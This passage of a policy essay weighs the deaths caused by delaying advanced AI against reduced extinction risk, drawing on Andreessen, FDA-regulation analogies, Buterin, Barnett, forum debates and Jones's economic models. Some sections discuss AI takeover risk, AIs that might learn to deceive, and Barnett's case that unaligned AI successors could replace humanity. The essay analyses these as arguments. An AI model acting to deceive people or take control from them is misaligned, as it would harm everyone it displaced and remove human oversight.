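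Verdon's case goes beyond saving lives. He measures a civilisation's progress by how much energy it captures and uses, and he expects societies that stop advancing to die out. He imagines a world that suppressed AI and later had no defence against an asteroid. This accelerationist appeal to natural risk has force only against a very long ban, because the chance that an asteroid at least 5 kilometres across strikes during a 50-year pause is about 1 in 120,000.

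Some people who do give a number for the deaths are more sympathetic to caution. One essayist, who wants developers to move much more slowly, still thought a Twitter user's objection to a moratorium deserved full consideration. The essayist wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of these deaths. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses 170,000 a day. People who hope superintelligence will arrive in time to stop them ageing sometimes count only deaths from ageing, about 100,000 a day.

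### Where the daily figure comes from

The counts of deaths from all causes are based on United Nations population data. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock* cites the UN's 2024 projections of 63,135,984 deaths a year, or 172,975 a day. Nobody knows the number that precisely. The historical series in Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) ends in 2023, and the UN's totals for later years are forecasts.

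At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 7.5 per 1,000 in a world population of 8.2 billion. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* gives a slightly higher rate for 2025, 7.67 per 1,000. The figure of 150,000 a day comes to 55 million a year, 13 percent below the current total, and is probably rounded from an older estimate.

Most people who die are over 70, but about 5 million children under five also die each year. Cardiovascular disease causes nearly a third of all deaths. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, about 16 percent of the total, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. Old age greatly raises the risk of both diseases, and of dying from infections and accidents. The estimated 100,000 deaths a day from ageing would be 58 percent of all deaths.

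AI could do different things for these groups. Many of the young children die of infections that existing vaccines and drugs can prevent or treat, so they need money, clinics and clean water more than new discoveries. An 80-year-old with heart failure and cancer would gain only a little time from a cure for only one of those diseases. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing to postpone most deaths for long.

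### From deaths during a delay to deaths caused by it

A pause adds deaths only after the date when more capable AI would otherwise have started saving lives. *Guys I might be an e/acc* gives a guess of 40 years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. On that guess, the added deaths from a ten-year pause starting now would all occur between 40 and 50 years from now.

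There would probably be more deaths from delay than an estimate based on today's death count would show. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that an older population has a higher overall death rate even if the risk at each age is the same. The world's population is ageing, and Statistics Times expects yearly deaths to exceed births from 2084.

Suppose instead that superintelligence is ready today and developers wait five years to launch it. At 63 million deaths a year, 315 million people die during the wait. For illustration, assume that superintelligence could prevent 60 percent of deaths, that other medicine would prevent 15 percent anyway, and that the launch has an 80 percent chance of going well. The expected number of deaths caused by the delay is then

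315 million × (0.60 − 0.15) × 0.80 ≈ 113 million

This is just over a third of the people who die during the five years. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Deaths caused by a five-year delay |
|---|---|
| None | 113 million |
| Superintelligence could prevent 90 percent of deaths | 189 million |
| Superintelligence could prevent 30 percent of deaths | 38 million |
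| Other medicine would prevent no deaths | 151 million |
| Other medicine would prevent 45 percent of deaths | 38 million |
| The launch has a 95 percent chance of going well | 135 million |
| The launch has a 50 percent chance of going well | 71 million |

All of these numbers are well below 315 million, but the smallest is still 38 million people. In the original example, a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.4 percentage points would prevent as many deaths among people alive now as it caused.

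Treatments would take time to reach everyone, so many of the deaths caused by a pause would come after it ended. If access grows steadily from nobody to everybody over ten years, only about 28 million of the 113 million deaths happen during the pause. The other 85 million happen in the ten years after it ends, because every stage of the rollout comes five years late. Counting only deaths during the pause would miss three-quarters of the total. With a slower rollout, more of the deaths would come after the pause, but the total would not change as long as the same treatments eventually reached the same share of people and other medicine did not improve in the meantime.

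If other medicine improves, a slow rollout of superintelligence's treatments reduces the number of deaths that delay would cause. Suppose ordinary research would produce the same treatments in 30 years. If superintelligence also needed 30 years to get its treatments to patients, launching it today would save nobody, so a pause would cause no deaths. At the other extreme, one opponent of a pause guessed that ending ageing would take 50 to 100 years with superintelligence and more than 1,000 without it. If that is right, other medicine would hardly reduce the number of deaths from delay. But many people alive now, perhaps most, would die before the treatments arrived even if developers launched superintelligence immediately.

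People disagree about how fast AI could advance medicine. One reply to *The costs of caution*, the essay that used the figure of 150,000 deaths a day, accepts that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would greatly speed up medical research. But it predicts diminishing returns, because a shortage of researchers is often not the bottleneck. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine very quickly, for example, then spent most of a year testing it and preparing to manufacture it. Superintelligence might shorten trials too, but nobody has shown by how much.

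### The unseen victims of drug regulation

Critics of drug regulation have made a similar argument for decades. In the United States, companies cannot market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it as safe and effective. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) describes two ways that requiring extensive testing can lead to deaths. Some patients die before a better drug reaches them, and others die for lack of drugs that companies never developed because testing was too expensive.

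A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* warns against judging the agency only by the harmful drugs it approves. If faster approval led to hundreds more deaths from bad drugs but saved thousands of other patients, the public would be better off.

Officials have strong reasons to fear approving a dangerous drug more than delaying a good one. As The Daily Signal explains, the victims of a dangerous drug are easy to see, and the officials who approved it may lose their jobs. Deaths caused by a good drug's delay go unnoticed, since the patients and their families never learn that it could have saved them. Econlib quotes a complaint from the FDA that congressional hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count, which put intense pressure on staff to reject new drugs.

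Andreessen does not mention drug approval in the manifesto, but two writers on his reading list are closely associated with this reasoning. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat argued in 1850 that people should judge a policy by its unseen effects as well as its visible ones. Milton Friedman later applied the idea to the FDA.

The comparison with AI works well for political incentives. Survivors would know whom to blame if a government allowed an AI system that killed thousands of people, but if it signed a treaty that delayed a cancer treatment by five years, no family could be sure that the treaty had caused a relative's death. Politicians might therefore keep a pause in place for longer than the danger justified.

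But the evidence is much weaker for AI. Critics of the FDA could measure delays because European regulators often approved the same drugs years earlier. In 1978 the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug, could save 10,000 lives a year in the United States. No country has superintelligence, so nobody can compare patients who have access to it with patients who don't. Even the practolol estimate shows how uncertain such benefits can be. By 1978 the manufacturer had largely withdrawn the drug because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes, although safer drugs of the same type went on to save many lives.

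The analogy fails most clearly on how much harm a wrong approval can do. People who defend strict drug regulation usually cite thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries. It injured thousands of children, but most people never took it, and governments could remove it from sale.

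More recent cases are limited in the same way. ProPublica's *FDA repays industry by rushing risky drugs to market* describes Nuplazid, a drug for psychosis in people with Parkinson's disease that the FDA fast-tracked in 2016. The agency received 6,800 reports of harm among patients taking it, including 887 deaths. Such reports do not prove that the drug was responsible, and even if it caused every death, doctors could stop prescribing it.

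A failed launch of superintelligence could kill 8.2 billion people, including those who had refused to use it. That is about 130 times as many as die in a year, and nobody could withdraw the superintelligence afterwards. Comparing the two kinds of mistake is still the right method, but the answer depends mainly on the probability of extinction, which drug regulators never have to estimate. The drug argument shows that caution can kill people without anyone noticing, but it cannot show that caution about AI kills more people than it saves.

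### Critics who favour technology

Several critics of the manifesto share Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*, whose writer claims to be a big fan of technology in the abstract, accuses Andreessen of fighting a straw man. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) treats most of the text as a familiar statement of his faith in progress but says he went too far near the end, where he lists "risk management" and "tech ethics" among the names of the campaign he opposes.

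A commentary in Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Yudkowsky was, at least in effect, since the shutdown he had proposed that March might not have exempted AI for biology. The commentary's other objection, about the lives that AI could end, is harder to answer. Andreessen leaves those lives out of his count.

In another reply to *The costs of caution*, someone recalled thinking about the trade-off while their wife was dying. They still thought the risks were too great and favoured caution, even if that meant people like her could not benefit.

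Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to the manifesto in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thinks AI is fundamentally different from earlier inventions and deserves unusual care, because it could become more intelligent than people and might wipe them out.

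Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. People would give priority to technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, instead of speeding up everything. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen observes that Buterin's essay combines ideas that people often consider incompatible and cannot be reduced to "slow down" or "go faster".

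If Buterin's approach worked, a pause would do less harm. Better vaccines and cleaner air would prevent some of the pandemic deaths that Andreessen expects AI to prevent, and would reduce the background risk while people waited. They would do much less about heart disease, cancer and dementia, which kill far more people than pandemics do in a typical year.

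## Matthew Barnett's case for people alive now

Unlike Andreessen, Matthew Barnett takes the danger of AI into account. Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, accepts that AI could drive humans extinct but thinks this fairly unlikely. He argues that people who think delay does little harm give too little weight to everyone now alive. He began in September 2023 by warning about pauses that never end, and by 2025 he was defending faster development in general.

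### How a short pause could become a long one

In the 2023 essay, Barnett left open whether a brief pause would be worthwhile. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. This estimate includes restrictions that eventually end.

Some of Barnett's precedents ended quickly, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, but others lasted. A 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident grew into a complete phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to last by default too, because a model might hide its intentions and developers may not be able to prove it safe for decades or even centuries. These cases show that a temporary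 ban can become permanent, but they are too few to support a figure as specific as 10 to 50 percent.

Barnett argued that keeping such a pause in force for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that raised it by 1,000 percent would lose its effect within about a decade. In 2023 he put the cost of 10^24 operations, perhaps enough to train human-level AI, at around $1 million. Scher and colleagues later chose 10^24 operations as their legal limit. Barnett also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, just as communist rule still shapes voting in eastern Germany.

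One reader replied that governments would abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, a very long pause threatens freedom less than Barnett feared, but it is more likely to end before the safety research is finished.

### Four assumptions behind negligible delay

Barnett traced the belief that delay does almost no harm to Bostrom's 2003 figure of 10 million years. He identified four assumptions behind it: that value grows in proportion to resources, so two galaxies are worth twice as much as one; that existing people are replaceable, so nothing is lost if equally happy strangers take their place; that delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation will be; and that a benefit counts for as much in a million years as today. Barnett found none of these assumptions overwhelmingly compelling and considered the combination weak.

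Bostrom's conclusion can hold even if some of these assumptions are false. If value levels off as resources grow, the galaxies that humanity loses by starting late matter even less. But the whole future is then also worth less compared with the lives of people alive now. If it is worth 100 times as much as those lives, cutting risk by one percentage point would still make up for about 135 years of deaths at Carlsmith's rate of 0.75 percent a year. If it is worth ten times as much, the figure falls to about 15 years. So rejecting the first assumption can reduce the 10 million years to something like a human lifetime, but only if value levels off very early.

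Denying that people are replaceable makes little difference by itself. One supporter of faster development put the number of potential future people above 10^23 and called it "ghastly" to let them reduce everyone alive to a rounding error. With that many future people, each living person would have to count about 16 trillion times as much as a future one for a year's deaths to outweigh one percentage point of risk. Giving the living extra weight is therefore not enough to change the result. Someone who finds it unacceptable has to refuse to add the two groups together, or doubt that anyone can predict effects on people so far in the future.

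Barnett's objection to the third assumption is strong against very long delays. After a million years of cultural and biological evolution, humanity's descendants might value things that people today would find worthless. If human values are fragile enough to go wrong in AI, he reasoned, they could go wrong in humans too. This worry is much weaker over ten or thirty years, and delay might improve the future if people used the time well. Still, if each year of waiting made the eventual civilisation even 0.1 percent less valuable, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would offset only ten years of delay.

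Discounting is the most powerful of the four objections, since a constant rate of 1 percent a year makes a benefit 1,000 years away nearly worthless. Barnett later defended a small discount rate on practical grounds, because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. But most of that uncertainty should be counted elsewhere in the calculation, and discounting for it as well would count it twice. The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefit is part of background risk, and doubt about whether a pause makes AI safer should lower the estimated safety gain.

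### What else could go wrong during a very long pause

Barnett noted that over long enough periods, dangers other than AI become significant, and that a stable world government might come to see stagnation as desirable. He did not find either outcome especially plausible. The first, however, is close to certain if a pause lasts long enough. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an even chance of catastrophe within about 700 years. At the superforecasters' estimate for all non-AI risks combined, 1 in 13,000 a year, reaching an even chance takes about 9,000 years.

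Economic theory gives his worry some support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that technological stagnation leaves people exposed to any dangerous technology that already exists, though many models treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Growth can shorten the exposure by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. The rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is therefore usually above zero, and may be high. This is a stronger objection to halting all progress than to halting one kind of AI, since research on vaccines and other defences could continue during an AI pause.

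For someone who values the long future, a pause that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. A 1% chance of that outcome would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety. Barnett found it paradoxical that people who care about humanity's potential would take this risk.

### Could AI successors replace the lost future?

Barnett's later essays challenge the impersonal case for delay, even if the pause is short. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he asks whether a future run by AIs that do not share human preferences would be much worse than one run by humans. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing or preference satisfaction as possible, has no built-in reason to favour humans. If the AIs were conscious, or had preferences that mattered morally, their civilisation might be as good as a human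 one.

He gives several reasons to take this seriously. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so it may not be rare. AIs trained on human writing would probably absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. Humans are also poor utilitarians. Most want to preserve wild nature, for example, while less sentimental AIs might instead build data centres full of happy minds.

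Barnett concludes that only "human species preservationism", which values the species over and above its members, clearly favours a long delay. He writes that someone who held this view would postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years to make extinction one percentage point less likely. But if other dangers continued, that trade would be bad even for the species. At a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, waiting a century would add about 9.5 percentage points of risk, compared with the one point it removes.

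In 2025 Barnett applied this reasoning to what he called the standard case for delaying AI. He argued that AIs that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. He compared this to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next. In his view, everyone's death would still be a terrible loss, but it would fall on the same people whom a pause would deprive of better medicine. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe would be far worse than the loss of those lives must, he argued, care about the human species for its own sake. He accepted that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, for instance that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but he thought advocates of delay rarely did.

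The argument works only if AI successors are nearly as valuable as humans. If an AI civilisation were worth half as much as a human one, preventing an AI takeover would still save half the future's value, and the delay justified by one percentage point less risk would fall from Bostrom's 10 million years to 5 million. Even if it were worth 99 percent as much, the same reduction would justify a delay of 100,000 years. The argument is stronger if there is also a background risk of 0.1 percent a year. One percentage point less AI risk would then justify a delay of about ten years if an AI future is worthless, five if it is worth half as much as a human one, and one if it is worth nine-tenths as much.

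Critics doubted that a future shaped by unaligned AIs would be nearly as valuable as a human one. One argued that humans pass on their values through shared genes and culture, and have obligations to their descendants that they do not have to arbitrary machines. Another objected that Barnett assumed comparable value without evidence and then demanded that others disprove it. A reader replied to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that the kind of beings who exist in the future may matter much more than their number, and that thoughtful humans are more likely than AIs to create the kinds the reader would value.

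Barnett answered that there is so little evidence about future AIs that they could as easily turn out better than humans as worse. He therefore withholds judgment on the impersonal question and bases his decision on the interests of living people. But ignorance about AI successors is also a reason to wait. Humanity can delay and still hand the future to AIs once it understands them better, but it cannot take the future back after dying out.

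Some critics have suspected a commercial motive. In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant said Mechanize's founders treated the end of humanity as if it did not matter much. Another thought they had held similar views long before they started the company. Barnett's 2024 essay supports the second participant's view. He has also consistently written that human extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed.

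### A billion deaths from ten lost years

While defending the 2025 essay, Barnett wrote that delaying major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. That is more than the number of people who would die from all causes in ten years, which is 630 million at 63 million deaths a year. In another comment, Barnett used 68 million a year to allow for an ageing population, which gives 680 million. A billion might be right for a decade much later in the century, when there will be more old people, but many of those who would die then have not been born yet.

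Barnett's most careful calculation is in the comment with the lower figure. He supposed that AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then save an expected 82 million people, or 1 percent of humanity, but lose 680 million, or 8.3 percent. He added that even a two-year pause with the same benefit would lose more lives than it saved, since about 136 million people would die during it.

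Both totals count every death as one that AI would have prevented. The earlier calculation for a five-year delay assumed that superintelligence could prevent 60 percent of deaths and that other medicine would prevent 15 percent anyway. With those shares and a 98 percent chance of a good launch, the ten-year pause leads to about 300 million additional deaths. That is still nearly four times the number of lives it saves, so Barnett's conclusion stands. The two-year pause leads to about 60 million additional deaths, fewer than the 82 million lives it saves, so it becomes worthwhile.

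The effect of delay also depends on a person's age. Barnett was answering someone in their mid-twenties who thought slowing AI was very much in their own interest. He replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3 percent chance of dying before he turns 45. That is about 0.2 percent a year, less than a third of the average for everyone alive, so a young man gains from delay even if safety research is fairly slow. Barnett then asked whether the person had any elderly relatives, who would be more likely to die during a delay.

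### How much safety is worth a year?

In *Winning the power to lose*, published in May, Grace (2025) compared accelerationists who win control of AI policy to a dog that escapes onto a road. The dog wins the struggle with its owner, but its fate depends on how dangerous the road is. She argued that who is right matters more than who is in charge, because everyone benefits from a good future and nobody benefits from being dead. Barnett replied beneath the essay that the two sides often disagree about values as well as facts. In the discussion that followed, people compared unusually directly how much existential risk they would weigh against a year of delay.

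Logan Riggs argued that because roughly 1 percent of people die each year, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 percentage point to be justified. (The actual death rate is closer to 0.7 percent.) Michael Dickens objected that this gives no weight to people not yet born, and Riggs agreed that counting them would drastically lower the required reduction.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was the participant mentioned earlier who would accept a year's delay to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or by 0.002 points if deaths were the only harm from waiting. He gave the 0.1 figure for a world in which the US government already took the danger seriously. He guessed that each year carries roughly a 1 percent chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, that could leave AI development in less careful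 hands. If such a shock made the eventual launch ten percentage points more dangerous, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points of risk. Unlike ordinary background risk, this one comes from shocks that make AI more dangerous, even if they don't end civilisation themselves.

Even 0.002 percentage points gives people alive now far more weight than Bostrom's calculation does, because it is 20,000 times as large as the loss of one year from a billion-year future.

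Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where the discussion took place, first read the 0.1 points as simply trading extinction risk for earlier benefits. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent chance of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and thought society would endorse a risk closer to 0.01 percent. After Greenblatt explained about the shocks, Habryka agreed that the higher figure made sense. Greenblatt was less sure that governments would refuse, since they already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce with some sacrifice.

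Dividing the 0.7 percent of people who die each year by any of these figures shows how much worse than ordinary deaths a person considers extinction, for the same number of people killed:

| Risk reduction that justifies a year's delay | Whose figure | Main basis | How much worse extinction is than the same number of ordinary deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 point | Riggs, and Barnett's guess at common-sense values | Yearly deaths; what people spend money on | About the same |
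| 0.1 points | Greenblatt's guess at common-sense values | People mind deaths in old age less | 7 times |
| 0.1 points | Greenblatt's own view | Shocks that make a later launch more dangerous | Does not apply |
| 0.01 points | Habryka's guess at what society would endorse | What governments would refuse to risk | 70 times |
| 0.002 points | Greenblatt's own view, without shocks | Deaths as the only cost of delay | 350 times |

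Barnett's figure of nearly 1 point reflects what he thinks most people value. He pointed out that societies spend vastly more on health care and medical research than on preventing extinction. They also run up debts, save little and have fewer children. He took this as a sign that people care mainly about those already alive.

Greenblatt replied that by this standard people hardly care about ageing either, since anti-ageing research gets even less money than efforts to prevent catastrophes. He thought the death rate of Americans in their thirties, 0.25 percent a year, was a fairer guide. He halved it to allow for people's special concern for children, which brought him back to about 0.1 percent. Barnett answered that campaigns against smoking, air pollution and obesity reduce the damage that accumulates with age, and that people would pay a great deal for treatments that worked. Greenblatt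 partly accepted this.

Spending is a poor measure of how much people fear extinction. Someone who pays to prevent extinction can barely affect the outcome and shares any benefit with 8 billion others, whereas buying medicine benefits the buyer directly. People may also spend little on a danger because they have not heard of it or do not believe in it.

The same dispute came up again in 2026 in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. One critic noted that governments set climate rules with the coming decades in mind and plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens and may even leave future generations worse off through debt. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's figure is consistent with that distinction, since it makes extinction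 much worse than ordinary deaths without giving future people equal weight.

Barnett uses a thought experiment to argue that most people care little about the species itself. In one scenario, everyone alive enjoys 100 years of utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, but new humans take their place. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the scenarios differ both in how living people fare and in whether humanity survives. A fairer test would give the living the same fate in both scenarios and vary only who came afterwards.

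None of these figures accounts for consent. David Patterson, another participant, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with a drug that had a 10 percent chance of killing her and a 50 percent chance of extending her life to 200. The drug would raise her life expectancy, but her mother would be furious. In a separate discussion, an opponent of pausing made the reverse case by comparing a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. Launching and pausing both impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it, so consent alone cannot determine which is better.

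### Where values decide and where facts do

Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 percent. In 2023 he based his optimism partly on GPT-4, which seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality and to act on them. GPT-4's behaviour showed that a model could recognise human values, but it was weaker evidence that a much more capable model would follow them. He accepted that AIs might learn to deceive people, though he saw no particular reason to expect it.

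He also doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce the 4 percent. In his view, safety research depends on constant feedback from building AI and using it in the real world, and a pause would cut this off. Greenblatt's proposal for a well-timed two-year pause, described earlier, partly addresses this objection. It would stop only the growth of underlying capability, so people could keep finding new uses for existing systems, but researchers would learn nothing from more capable models. Greenblatt also starts from a much higher risk of an AI takeover, about 30 percent.

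With risks as far apart as 4 and 30 percent, the same moral standard asks very different things of safety research:

| Risk reduction that justifies a year's delay | Share of the danger to remove in a year if AI risk is 4% | Share if AI risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 points | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 points | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 0.002 points | 0.05% | 0.007% |

For someone who shares Greenblatt's view of the facts, the moral dispute hardly affects whether a short pause is justified. Cutting a 30 percent risk by a third in two years removes 5 percentage points a year, five times what even Barnett's standard requires. If the risk is thought to be 4 percent, the answer can depend on values. Research that removed 1 percent of that risk each year would easily justify waiting by Habryka's standard but fall far short by Barnett's.

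Barnett has said he would seriously consider supporting PauseAI, and might even campaign for it, if a five-year delay cut existential risk by something like 10 percentage points. Two people in that discussion replied that they expected a reduction of about that size or more. Barnett would reject a five-year delay that cut the risk by only 0.001 points, as would Greenblatt, whose lowest threshold is ten times as high.

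Barnett puts the risk at only 4 percent, so a 10-point cut is impossible. If we count only the deaths of people alive now, and assume that AI would have prevented all of them, a five-year delay is justified only if it reduces the risk by about 3.7 points. Even research that made AI perfectly safe would justify a wait of no more than about five and a half years. His doubts about safety research therefore matter mainly for shorter pauses, and for people who give future generations some weight.

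## Charles Jones's economic models of growth against extinction risk

Barnett measured the harm of a pause mainly in deaths. Economists also count the income people would forgo, so they need a way to compare higher living standards with a chance of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built two simple models to make this comparison. Under his preferred assumptions, faster growth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction, but the acceptable risk rises above 25 percent if AI also halves death rates.

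### Trading growth for a yearly risk of extinction

In the first model, a planner who values everyone's welfare equally decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ that everyone dies. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first term is the chance that humanity survives. The second is the yearly wellbeing, u, of a person whose consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), on a scale where death counts as zero. In this simplified model, all the growth and danger arrive at once. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

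The planner should stop the AI when another year's danger costs as much as another year's growth is worth. That happens when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ δ

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". Growth divided by risk is then 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption instead of six.

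How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for wellbeing,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where ū is a constant and a higher γ means that income loses value faster. (If γ is 1, log c replaces the second term.) When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2, even infinite income would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth, and a single doubling would achieve half of that.

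| γ | Most that infinite income could add to wellbeing | Years to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in the first row only because wellbeing keeps rising as people become dozens of times richer. In the other two rows, people soon have most of the wellbeing that money can buy, but extinction would still take away everything else they value about being alive.

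The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of γ, because the ratio of growth to risk is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. People with less money would accept more danger. If γ is 2, an average American should refuse 10 percent growth at any yearly risk above 1.7 percent, whereas someone with half as much to spend should accept up to 4 percent. Jones's figures describe the United States, so they probably understate the risk that people in poorer countries would accept for faster growth.

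### When AI also lowers death rates

Jones's second model offers the planner a single choice: adopt AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with safe AI)

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income at once, same death rate | Infinite income at once, half the death rate |
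|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income barely changes how much extinction risk is worth accepting. Halving the death rate changes it greatly, because longer life does not lose value the way extra income does. Jones says lower mortality and existential risk are in the same units, since both alter a person's chance of being alive.

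Most of the increase comes from the effect of a lower death rate on how the future is discounted. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent death rate, so wellbeing counts for 2 percent less with each year further into the future. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25 percent risk of losing everything, before adding any gain in income. The same calculation applies to one selfish person who is slightly impatient and has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, so the result does not depend on counting future generations.

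This result is the most useful one for opponents of a pause such as Barnett, and Bostrom's 2026 paper also makes longer lives the main benefit of AI. But the figure of 25 to 30 percent depends on Jones's assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine halved it after 50 years, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 and fast growth would fall from 29 to about 20 percent. Other changes would raise the figure. A constant 1 percent death rate gives everyone another 100 years on average, far more than most adults can expect. For someone with 40 years left, halving the yearly risk of death would by itself justify a 36 percent chance of extinction.

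Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that accounting for this view would lower the acceptable risk. Habryka, for example, guessed that society would endorse treating extinction as about 70 times worse than the same number of ordinary deaths.

Giving more weight to future generations makes the planner more cautious if AI only raises income, but less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. With infinite income and γ at 2, reducing the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the first case and raises it from 30 to 91 percent in the second. Birth rates stay fixed in the model, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future values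 that growth very highly.

Jones checked whether this result depended on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This result still assumes that longer lives increase the population. If land or resources limited the population, longer lives would mean fewer births, the total number of people alive would not change, and the impersonal case for taking a large risk would mostly disappear.

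### Accepting a risk when waiting could reduce it

Neither model measures the cost of delay. The first leaves out when AI is adopted, and the second compares adopting AI now with never having it. A planner who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than live without AI forever may still prefer to wait ten years for a lower risk. Jones acknowledges this in his conclusion, writing that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further and only then apply calculations like his.

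Jones's assumptions can be used to calculate when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10 percent growth and halve the death rate, and the launch risk is 20 percent. Under his rule, launching is better than a permanent ban. But waiting a year is better than launching now if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points, and waiting ten years is better if it lowers the risk to below about 17 percent. In the earlier example, where research removes 10 percent of the danger each year, the risk after ten years is 7 percent. So the values that justify a large gamble over never having AI also justify a substantial pause, provided safety research works.

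Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), an online extension of Jones's paper, adds two things to the first model, one of which is ordinary economic growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off. With γ close to 1, 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly risk, this growth reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. The total risk of extinction falls from about 31 to 14 percent, because people no longer have to choose between AI and permanent stagnation. The change matters less if AI would bring 30 percent growth, because 2 percent is small by comparison.

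Houlden also models progress on safety during a pause. In one version, a six-month pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and AI then brings 30 percent growth. The pause raises welfare only when extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27 percent more valuable. In most other cases it causes a loss, sometimes of around 0.4 percent, because it delays AI's benefits.

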